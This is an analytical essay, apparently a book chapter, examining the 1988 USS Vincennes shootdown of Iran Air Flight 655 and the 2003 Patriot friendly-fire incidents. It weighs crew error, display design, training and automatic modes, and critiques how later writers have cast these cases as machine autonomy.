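The first public account attributed the crew's mistakes to the computer. On the day of the shootdown, Crowe announced that the aircraft had been outside the air corridor and diving, at a speed of more than 500 miles an hour and an altitude between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later contrasted each of these statements with Fogarty's findings. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Crowe had presented the figures as what Aegis had tracked. They are close to those in a message the Vincennes sent after the shootdown, which reported the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots (about 512 miles an hour). The tapes showed the airliner flying no faster than 385 knots before the missiles hit.

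Fogarty concluded that the figure of 7,800 feet probably came from the airliner's fall into the sea. It passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile struck, and several of the crew misremembered this as happening before the launch. One of them testified that he had not been able to get the number out of his mind.

In August, blame shifted from the computer to the crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Probe Not Over, Reagan Says* reported leaks that the inquiry would clear Aegis and find that the crew, unnerved by the gunboats, had misread accurate data. The published report confirmed the leaks. Fogarty judged Aegis's performance excellent and added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

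Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's Medical Corps to explain how trained operators could report a descent while their consoles showed a climb. They arrived after the formal hearings had closed. They suggested *scenario fulfilment*, the misreading of new information so that it fits an event one already expects. On this account, the petty officer who reported the descent had become sure that he was watching an F-14 attack and unconsciously distorted the data to match. He also thought that the officer in charge of his section was weak, and took over the lead himself. Fogarty adopted the idea tentatively, writing that such distortion "may have played a major role".

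He also offered two more mundane explanations, which retellers have mostly passed over. The petty officer might have called out only distances, which his listeners took for heights, or he might have swapped the two figures on his readout. Such a mix-up is plausible because, in the last minute, the distance in miles and the height in thousands of feet were nearly the same number. At 12 miles the airliner was at 12,370 feet. Anyone who heard "fourteen, twelve, ten" could have taken a shrinking distance for a falling height. Crist gives the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate that such a mix-up would produce. However, it would not explain the high speeds that the crew remembered.

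The senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crowe called the error "by far the most puzzling mistake" but doubted that it was decisive, because the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. He also thought that identifying the aircraft as an F-14 made little difference, because the track would otherwise have stayed "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crist, reading the same evidence, dated the misleading reports to the last minute and forty seconds and thought that the final one "may have been pivotal". Fogarty, in a passage on commercial traffic, described altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft means no harm.

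When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers already had the F-14 report, the unanswered warnings and the closing course, and he waited. Before he gave the order to fire, the aircraft came nearer and the reports of a descent began. Either could have led him to fire, so his conduct doesn't show whether the descent reports were decisive. He testified that altitude was one piece of information among many.

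If Crowe was right, it matters little who misread the altitude. On his account, the airliner's fate depended on a rule that presumed hostility, an airfield shared by fighters and airliners, a gun battle under the flight path and less than four minutes to think. *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (Rochlin, 1990) took this wider view early, treating the case as a failure of control in large and complex military systems. But Crowe, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had an interest in his conclusion, which allowed him to concede the mistakes while defending the decision and placing the principal responsibility on Iran.

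### What the equipment made hard to see

Aegis recorded the climb, but this shows only that the correct altitude was somewhere in the system. Four large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers displayed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not display its altitude in real time. To see the altitude, an operator had to select the aircraft and look at a small readout on his own console, which also listed the track number, identity, grid position, course, speed, transponder codes, bearing and distance. The readout gave only the current altitude, so to know whether the aircraft was climbing, the operator had to remember an earlier figure and compare the two.

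The engineer Matt Jaffe had protested that the system did not display changes in altitude. After the shootdown, Crowe and the Secretary of Defense visited a mock-up of the control room, and Crowe then recommended that the Navy look into putting the word "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. *Machine Failing* links such flaws to a procurement process that limits military users' input while contractors write the software.

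The crew might not have looked at a better altitude display. The adviser on air defence had the correct height on a console in front of him, and he passed on the reports of a descent without checking. But he was also handling the ship's radio reports to the task force, and Rogers had given him a larger role when he reorganised the room for the Persian Gulf. The adviser became Rogers's main source on the air picture, and the usual coordinator, who was inexperienced, became little more than a console operator. Crist thought that the change had removed a second check. Rogers did not normally use his readout, and his own screen was set to the gunboats. The best argument for an arrow or a word on the large screens, showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, is that none of them would have had to do anything extra to see it.

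The display in front of the adviser also reduced the air corridor, which was 20 miles wide, to a single line slightly west of the true centre. Flight 655 was 3.37 miles from the centre, well inside the corridor. Rogers treated the deviation as evidence that it was not an airliner, because the airliners he had watched before kept to the middle.

The false transponder reading has a more mechanical explanation. The identification supervisor could select an aircraft on his screen, but his transponder panel picked up replies only from a certain distance, called the range gate, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. According to Fogarty's reconstruction, he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not adjust the gate for almost 90 seconds. The airliner moved towards the ship while the panel was still set to the distance of the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day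 could carry radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the query, and its reply would have appeared on the panel as though it came from the airliner.

Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the reply, and Crist called the explanation only plausible. The tapes support it. The main computer always matched transponder replies to particular tracks, and it never attached a Mode II code to Flight 655. The panel did not always match replies to tracks. The ship's equipment therefore produced two conflicting readings, and the crew acted on the less reliable one. Fogarty's report attributed the mistake to the supervisor and also recommended that the Navy find a way to make the gate follow the selected aircraft.

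### The second aircraft numbered 4474

In a later reconstruction, the Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) challenged the scenario fulfilment explanation, arguing that some of the crew had reported a real descent by a different aircraft.

Warships in a group share their radar pictures over a data link, and each aircraft in the shared picture has a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the number 4474. USS Sides detected the same aircraft and reported it as 4131. Aegis automatically merged the two tracks under 4131 and released 4474 for other use, and nothing alerted the operators to the change. By coincidence, USS Spruance, a destroyer in the Gulf of Oman, then gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet, and the British warship HMS Manchester relayed that track into the picture the Vincennes was receiving.

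Rogers described what happened next in interviews with Dotterway. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the four digits into a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and the system returned the A-6's figures. Rogers was told that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

Fogarty's own chronology includes part of this, without comment. At 06:51 Manchester reported 4474 as a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. In the next minute an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, and his readout showed an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots. This close match is Dotterway's best evidence, because expecting an attack might lead someone to see a dive, but it is less obvious why it would produce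 another aircraft's speed almost exactly. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but two aircraft had used 4474, one after the other.

Dotterway's statistics add much less. She plotted 18 heights that crew members remembered against the time and found a correlation of −0.49, a moderate tendency to remember the aircraft as lower later on. She then removed the memories that were within 2,000 feet of the tapes, and two more that seemed out of place. The remaining half or so had a correlation of −0.84, or −0.90 with the A-6's reading added. But she had removed most of the memories of a climbing aircraft, so the rest were bound to show a steeper descent, and the stronger correlation does not help identify the A-6. Many of the low heights, at 7,000 to 7,800 feet, also fit Fogarty's explanation that the crew were remembering the airliner's fall.

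The timing is another difficulty. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system by about 06:53:45, 40 seconds after the operator had looked at it. According to Crowe, the distances and heights reported to Rogers were correct until about then, and the damaging reports came afterward, at 11, 10 and 9 miles. Whoever made them could no longer have been reading the A-6's data. It is also unclear why an operator who did call up 4474 would have overlooked that it was 110 miles away.

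The track number can therefore explain one early answer to Rogers, and perhaps the remembered speeds, but not the series of reports in the last half-minute. *The Vicennes incident* is suitably cautious, saying only that the track number could have been a factor. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the Navy's own history office, goes further in *The Fog of War*. It states as fact that Rogers asked about 4474 and that the control room truthfully replied that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. That explanation rests largely on the word of Rogers, the captain, who had an obvious stake in it, although he told Dotterway that the track number was only part of the explanation.

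Scenario fulfilment can still explain part of the error, because accurate data about the wrong aircraft would have given the crew one more reason to expect a dive. The strongest sign that expectation influenced the crew concerns the aircraft's identification rather than its altitude. After the Mode II report, the petty officer who later announced the descent queried the aircraft again himself. He got only a Mode III reply, the kind any airliner gives, and continued to report an F-14.

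### Three uses of the case

In *Wired for War* (2009), the political scientist P. W. Singer used the Vincennes to warn about deferring to machines. In his account, the hard data showed that the aircraft was not a fighter, but the crew trusted the computer instead, and nobody challenged it.

The first part is correct. The second reverses the record, because the hard data came from the computer. Aegis recorded the aircraft's climb, moderate speed and Mode III code, but the crew relied instead on what their colleagues were saying. Rogers's adviser on air defence told the inquiry, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". This describes the opposite of automation bias. An operator applying an order assigned the "assumed enemy" label, and another operator attached the F-14 tag.

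Singer's claim that nobody challenged the identification is nearly right. One officer did question it aloud, and the captain acknowledged the comment, but nobody followed it up. Crowe noted that no one else in the control room disputed the F-14 label. However, the label the officer questioned was a human judgement displayed on a screen.

There is better evidence for Singer's worry outside the ship. The task force commander had no usable live data link and could not check what the Vincennes told him. Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among the commander's reasons for agreeing to the engagement. Captain Carlson of USS Sides also had the aircraft on radar. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he judged it to be an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed the Aegis ship had better information. In the inquiry's account, however, Carlson recalled deciding that the aircraft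 was no threat, partly because it would pass far from his own ship and an F-14 could do little to a warship, and then turning his attention to the patrol plane. Two of his men had taken it for an Iranian pilgrimage flight and said they had told a senior officer, who did not remember it. Even on the inquiry's account, people at a distance seem to have trusted the Vincennes more because of her equipment, although the crew operating that equipment trusted it less than they should have.

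Elsa Kania, a military technology analyst who, like Singer, cites the Patriot shootdowns, wrote in 2018 that Aegis misidentified the aircraft. Taken literally, this is false, because the system was not built to recognise types of aircraft. Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. In the week of the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* reported that Pentagon experts had known for years that weapons of this kind had no sure way of identifying a target that was out of sight. A crew using such a system has to identify the target, and on the Vincennes a person made the identification.

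The supervisor read the Mode II code from a panel that was picking up signals from the wrong place. Kania's sentence would be accurate if it said that the crew misidentified the aircraft and that the equipment made this mistake easy. The example would then be about a display that put a true signal next to the wrong aircraft, rather than a machine making a wrong judgement. Any system that combines several sensors has this hazard, whether or not it contains AI.

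The roboticist Ronald Arkin drew nearly the opposite lesson from Singer's. In work from 2008 onwards, he has argued that armed robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because robots need not suffer from scenario fulfilment. His example is the Vincennes, for which he cites a 1991 article by the political scientist Scott Sagan. In Fogarty's report, however, the medical team proposed scenario fulfilment only as a possible cause, to explain testimony that the inquiry never reconciled with the tapes. At least two other explanations remain open.

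The other explanations fit Arkin's argument quite well. A machine that read its own records would not have confused distance with height. It also would not have lost the airliner when the track number changed, because Aegis gave every aircraft a second, internal number that operators never saw, and Flight 655's stayed the same from detection until the missile hit. All of these errors arose where people took information from the machine or from one another, a step that a weapon firing by itself would not have.

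The transponder error is different because it involved matching a signal to the wrong source. Software also makes this mistake when its designers set the gate badly or leave out a case. On the Vincennes, the main computer matched the signal correctly and the panel did not, so whether a robot would repeat the mistake depends on how well it is designed.

Crowe's endorsement is the larger difficulty for Arkin's argument. Crowe listed six problems that Rogers could neither control nor discount: the surface battle, the take-off from a military airfield, the closing course, the absence of any telling electronic signal, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. None of them was a misperception. A robot with perfect data would have faced all six, and under the standing orders it would have started by treating the aircraft as an "assumed enemy". Fogarty warned that commanders could not disregard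 an aircraft even if it flew in a civilian corridor and gave a civilian code, because it might be on a suicide mission. A machine programmed with that premise could shoot down an airliner even if it read every fact correctly. Arkin's argument still supports a narrower claim, that automation could remove certain errors in reading and relaying data. Whether that would have saved Flight 655 depends on whether Crist or Crowe was right about the altitude.

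### Whether automatic mode would have spared the airliner

A bolder version of Arkin's argument is that the airliner might have survived if the crew had left Aegis in automatic mode. The closest support in the record is Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have engaged if the system had been his only source of information. But that opinion is about what a captain might decide after reading accurate data, rather than what a computer would decide.

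An automatic system's behavior depends on its firing rules, but the public version of the Department of Defense report redacts part of the list of rules in force that day. One unredacted rule allowed Aegis to label certain aircraft "assumed enemy" without human help, but only tracks above 55,000 feet at speeds of at least 1,150 knots. Flight 655 was flying at a quarter of that height and a third of that speed, so it would not have met the rule's conditions.

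If the rule for firing had been equally strict, automatic mode would not have fired on the airliner, but it would not have fired on a real F-14 either. Iranian F-14s usually patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, and Flight 655 was flying at about 380 when Rogers fired, so no setting based on speed alone could have distinguished them. A commander who expected an attack by F-14s is unlikely to have chosen a rule that excluded them.

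The other possibility is a looser rule based on the criteria the ship was actually using: a track labelled "assumed enemy", on a closing course, with no reply to warnings, inside 20 miles. Flight 655 met all of these conditions, none of which involved altitude. An automatic system following this rule would have fired when the plane came within 20 miles, more than a minute before Rogers did.

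## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns: design and training failures retold as machine autonomy

The crew of the Vincennes fired their missiles by hand. During the invasion of Iraq fifteen years later, the US Army ran Patriot batteries in automatic mode, and Patriot destroyed two aircraft. A crew fired on the first after the computer misclassified it, and a battery fired automatically on the second after an officer gave an order without realising what it would do. Some later writers have nonetheless cited both shootdowns as examples of a machine deciding to kill.

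A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where two people run the engagements. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board, the batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no orders to shoot down aircraft. The rules did allow them to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

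### Three incidents in eleven days

On 23 March a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The object did not answer an electronic query. The crew fired in self-defence, which the rules permitted, and killed both men in the aircraft.

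Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit the Tornado's descent. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

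The electronic query was part of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which works like the transponders in the Vincennes case. A correct reply identifies a friend, but the lack of a reply does not identify an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like a missile, sends none. Patriot could query aircraft in Mode 4, which was encrypted, or in the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado did not answer, most likely because its transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The British board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

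The crew's only check on the computer was the lack of a reply, which the computer had already counted as one sign of a hostile missile.

The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT was the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Hawley may have meant a shorter part of the sequence, but he uses the figure to illustrate how long crews have against ballistic missiles, and the computer had not classified the Tornado as one. The British board's figure is more reliable because the board had statements from British and American witnesses. The time available matters because the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for the aircraft's flight path to change. But waiting could have killed the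 crew if they had been facing a real missile.

Two days later, according to the dates in *Machine Failing*, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy air defence site and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. A lock means that a radar is following an aircraft closely, not necessarily that its crew intend to fire. The Defense Science Board's summary records the pilot's mistake, but not how Patriot's computer classified the F-16 or whether the battery's crew were considering a launch. Patriot radars had regularly been locking on to friendly aircraft, and one pilot complained afterwards, "We had no idea where the Patriots were." UPI (2003) reported that Nathan White, a Navy lieutenant, had named American Patriots among his top concerns in his last email home.

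White died on 2 April, when a Patriot missile hit his F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to his aircraft carrier. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had changed their procedures so that batteries kept their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

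That day the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who was overseeing the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the tactical director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Hawley does not say how long the director had to decide.

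The launcher fired a PAC-3, the newer of Patriot's two types of missile, which destroys its target by hitting it. Near the end of its flight, a PAC-3 searches for the target with its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found White's aircraft instead. In most accounts, including Hawley's from 2007, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a missile. But in his fuller account from 2017, the computer reported a missile where there was nothing, and the aircraft happened to be in the interceptor's path.

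Engineers call such false detections ghost tracks. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If it picks up another radar's pulse, it can calculate a false distance, and a series of false positions may look like the path of a falling missile. *Machine Failing* reports that this happened when Patriot radars stood close together and tracked the same aircraft. One of its sources is a 2004 paper that the MIT physicist Theodore Postol titled "An Informed Guess". Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference but doesn't explain the mechanism.

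NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had taken the F/A-18 for an incoming missile. If the two radars were interfering with each other, their agreement was very weak evidence of a real missile, though two independent reports would normally be good evidence.

The public learned about this slowly. In February 2004, while the Army's inquiry was still secret, Riggs (2004) asked in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, whether chronic faults in the upgraded system had contributed. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, noted that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings, which traced the shootdown to operators at two batteries. The published summary also reported that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but it did not explain why the mistake had happened.

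An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, which the Patriot system allows. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, because he believed the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. His view is hard to reconcile with the finding that soldiers broke procedures, and the public summary is too brief to resolve the conflict.

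### How many mistakes, and out of how many

Hawley puts Patriot's rate of fratricide, the military term for attacking one's own side, at 18 per cent. American units made eleven engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent, or three incidents in twelve engagements, citing the book *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official. The figures differ because the second includes the F-16 incident, which adds one to both numbers. But the Patriot battery did not fire at the F-16, so Hawley's figure is right if an engagement means a launch.

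Including the F-16 incident also tends to attribute the pilot's error to the machine. In April 2003 CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* described White's death as potentially the third known time that Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* later wrote that a Patriot had "mistakenly tracked" the F-16. The Defense Science Board described the F-16 incident as an American aircraft firing on a battery believed to be the enemy's.

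Neither percentage measures how often Patriot misjudged friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of fighting, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. An error rate of one in 10,000 sorties would have meant about four shootdowns. Many sorties must have stayed out of Patriot's range, so the rate for aircraft within range was higher.

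The share of mistaken shots was high partly because Iraq fired so few missiles for Patriot to destroy. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* lists nine missiles that the batteries destroyed and six that they did not engage because of where they were going to land. If the batteries had destroyed ninety, the same two mistakes would have been about 2 per cent of engagements. The Defense Science Board estimated 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged, and warned that at that ratio even a very rare error could kill friendly aircrew. The Board still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

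### What the investigators blamed

On 14 May 2004 the American and British authorities gave different explanations for the loss of the Tornado. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) attributed the misidentification to the failure of the British aircraft's transponder and reported that investigators had found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or how the US Army operated it.

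The three main investigations overlap a good deal, although the British one covered only the Tornado.

| Problem | Ministry of Defence | Defense Science Board | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Criteria too broad for the Iraqi threat | Software poorly matched to the conditions | Rules too "brittle" for ambiguous cases |
| Identification | Faulty transponder; missing Mode 1 codes | Mode 4 performed very poorly | Errors already seen in tests |
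| Information | Battery without its own link to headquarters | Weak links throughout the air defence system | Crews without a broad view of events |
| Training | Little practice with false alarms | Operators taught to trust the software | Rote drills and inexperienced crews |
| Planning and development | Return route did not allow for Patriot's position | Known IFF weakness never fixed | Testing too late to change the design |

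The transponder is the only component that clearly broke in the Tornado case. The computer applied its criteria, the battery's encrypted query worked and its crew followed their rules. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis that Nancy Leveson supervised, therefore examines how the parts interacted instead of looking for one that had failed. The Tornado case suits this system-safety approach because, for example, the aircraft's crew had a procedure for flying home with a dead transponder but could use it only if they knew theirs was dead.

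The Defense Science Board reported that identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed just as badly in training exercises, and its members remained "puzzled" that nobody had had the resolve to fix them. They also criticised the assumption that Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships routinely shared what they detected. The necessary links did not exist, and a battery in the field could be "very much alone".

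Hawley's research began in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked by email how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train. The team traced many of the operators' problems to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

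One such decision concerned the automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once an operator approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard did nearly everything itself. Hawley considers that reasonable for a nuclear war, in which commanders would accept a very high risk of error. But Patriot worked lower down, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles share the sky. He calls Patriot's rules brittle, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence what the computer did.

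The Army at first told its units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage every step. Patriot's apparent success made the Army confident, but operational tests then showed that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Later software did not fully correct this, and the training did not warn crews about it. According to Hawley, the developers assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested whether they could.

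The British board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The US Army's inquiry criticised their "rote drills" and considered the weapon too lethal for people with so little training. The Army routinely put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and moved them on before they could become experts.

*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, traces the problem further back, to the Pentagon's "waterfall" method of buying software, which brings soldiers in only at the end. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

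Ding uses this history to argue against Scharre's view that complex systems inevitably produce accidents like the shootdowns. Ding concedes that the ghost tracks were hard to foresee. But testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and operators and pilots knew about the trouble with IFF. Because these faults had already been reported, they are weak evidence that the shootdowns were inevitable.

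Ding also doubts that better operators would have helped much, because they had too little time and information to overrule the computer. He may be too pessimistic about the Tornado, since the British board thought that a delay would probably have saved it, and a crew that had practiced handling false alarms might have used more of the minute they had. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director only needed to know which mode his batteries were in. He could have learned that from training or from a display that warned him what "ready" would do.

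Hawley wants better training too, but his own evidence suggests it has limits. He writes that people are very poor at supervising an automated system for long periods, and that expecting them to do it reliably is often unreasonable. He is also not a neutral source, since he had warned the Army about automation in 1992 and the inquiries seemed to prove him right. But he criticises his own profession as well, whose specialists had worked on Patriot for about twenty years and, he concluded, "missed the elephants in the middle of the room".

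More human control also carried a risk. After White's death the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. Patriot launched nothing more in that war, and fortunately Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a less drastic measure that the Army adopted later, a setting called Weapon Safe that requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, but doesn't rely on an improvised use of that switch. But simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still frequent when the Army tested upgraded software in 2006.

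### Who decided to fire

Patriot did not override a human order not to shoot in any of the three incidents. The crew themselves fired on the Tornado, and in the F-16 incident the pilot fired on the battery. The F/A-18 shootdown is the only one that comes close to fitting the definition of an autonomous weapon, because after the order to bring the launchers to ready, the system engaged a target without anyone approving that particular shot. The interceptor's seeker then found the aircraft without human help.

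Popular accounts have tended to attribute autonomy to the wrong shootdown. The Tornado case became associated with "autonomous mode" because FlightGlobal used the phrase for a battery that was merely cut off from its headquarters. The AI Incident Database's entry on the F/A-18, *Incident 445*, describes an operator firing two missiles after the system misidentified the aircraft, and its headline refers to "approval to fire". (It also assigns Patriot to the Navy instead of the Army.) By Hawley's account, however, nobody meant to approve that shot. The F/A-18 is therefore the better example of a machine firing without a human decision, although the detailed public version depends heavily on Hawley.

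Hawley himself described the shootdowns in two ways in February 2011. In *Controlling armed robots* (2011), a letter to the editor of Armed Forces Journal, he called them an "oops moment", a phrase from Singer's *Wired for War*, and described Patriot as a robotic weapon that the Army had left in automatic mode. His article in the same magazine that month emphasised training, personnel policy and the Army's preoccupation with hardware. The two pieces do not contradict each other, since the letter also mentions inadequate training near the end, but a reader who saw only the letter would probably remember the shootdowns as a robot's malfunction.

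Hawley usually blames automation bias, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had been trained to trust the system, but they also had no direct link to headquarters, and the only check they had agreed with the computer. They may have been too trusting, but it is hard to identify any contrary evidence they ignored. The tactical director's order on 2 April was a mistake about what the system would do, not a case of believing its report too readily. The best evidence for bias in that case is the Army board's opinion that there were sufficient grounds to abort the missile after launch, which Hawley reports but does not accept.

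### The Scud that Patriot missed

In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because its computer had miscalculated the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer stored a slightly shortened value and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every count. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. The computer therefore searched the wrong part of the sky, found nothing and classified the original detection as false.

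*Machine Failing* points out that specialists knew about the fault and had already written a correction. They had not hurried to deliver it because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without a restart, which would have reset the clock.

Both cases can support the lesson that software developers may not know how soldiers use their product, but as technical failures they have little in common. The battery at Dhahran rejected a real missile, while the batteries in 2003 accepted false ones. A change that prevents one kind of error can easily cause more of the other. For example, if engineers program the computer to keep every doubtful track, fewer missiles get through but more friendly aircraft are at risk.

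*Poor programming* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), a reader's reply to Hawley's letter, confused the 2003 Patriot shootdowns with the Scud attack at Dhahran. Hawley had written about the aircraft that Patriot shot down, but the reply set out to correct him about "the Patriot missile fratricide of Pennsylvania National Guard troops". It described an incoming Scud that operators never saw on their screens, which can only be a version of Dhahran. An Iraqi missile killed those soldiers, so their deaths were not fratricide.

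The reply also got the fault wrong. Its writer, admittedly working from memory, thought the Scud had flown slightly outside the values in the computer's database, so the software treated it as an error and showed a blank screen. The writer didn't mention the clock and blamed "incompetent human programmers, engineers and management". That moves the blame from the machine back to people, but to the wrong people for the case Hawley was discussing.

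This confusion affected the proposed remedy. The writer wanted a system that always shows operators whatever is coming in, even if it matches nothing in the database. That is sensible advice for a battery that ignores a Scud, but on 2 April 2003 the system reported an incoming object that did not exist. The writer also argued that properly programmed robots would ask a person before doing anything dangerous, but the Patriot crew themselves decided to fire on the Tornado.

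### Whether the Army trusted machines more than the Navy

If training and rules caused the mistakes of 2003, another organisation with similar equipment might make different ones. Kahn and colleagues test this idea by comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can find a target, classify it and fire with or without a person's approval. The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and Army training rewarded quick reactions. On Aegis ships, several sailors help to identify each radar track, even when the computer could do so alone. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army relied more on the machine, and less on human judgement, than the Navy did.

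They quote Hawley in support but alter his words. Hawley wrote that an "automated system" with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. They quote him as writing "semi-automatic system", which turns a general warning into a claim about the mode in which a person must approve each shot. The change suits their argument that approval can become a formality, an argument the Tornado shootdown does give some support.

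Their description of the Army is supported by the evidence from the British board and Hawley, but their evidence about the Navy is weaker. Much of it comes from a September 1991 training manual, which warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning. The manual is dated three years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, so it cannot show what the cruiser's crew had learned, and the Navy may have written the warning because of the shootdown. The same passage tells crews who are short of time and have no correct reply to "assume that the contact is an enemy". Crews who follow that instruction can make the same mistake as the Patriot crew in Kuwait, even if they distrust the equipment.

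Kahn and colleagues offer the Vincennes as a case in which people trained to be sceptical of a machine failed to trust it when it was right. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the system was not built to do that. The record also does not show that the crew rejected the computer's data out of scepticism, since they hardly consulted it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in a note research that points to the design of the displays and to other biases.

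The two services also had different jobs. The Vincennes crew had nearly four minutes and a control room full of people, while the Patriot crew had about one minute and a van. Any organisation would probably delegate more to a computer in the second situation, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the Army's culture from that of the speed of the threats it faced. One naval shootdown and two by the Army are too few cases to separate them either. The Navy's preference for human decisions also did not prevent fratricide in December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another.

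The Army's history is better evidence that organisations shape how far crews rely on a machine. In the mid-1980s the Army told Patriot units to avoid automatic mode. After the Gulf War it came to rely on that mode, and after 2003 it slowly began to rely on it less. Automatic mode had been there from the start, and the Army decided each time how much to use it, although the equipment and the threats also changed over those years.

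## The 1983 Soviet false alarm: an officer's report retold as the decision that prevented war

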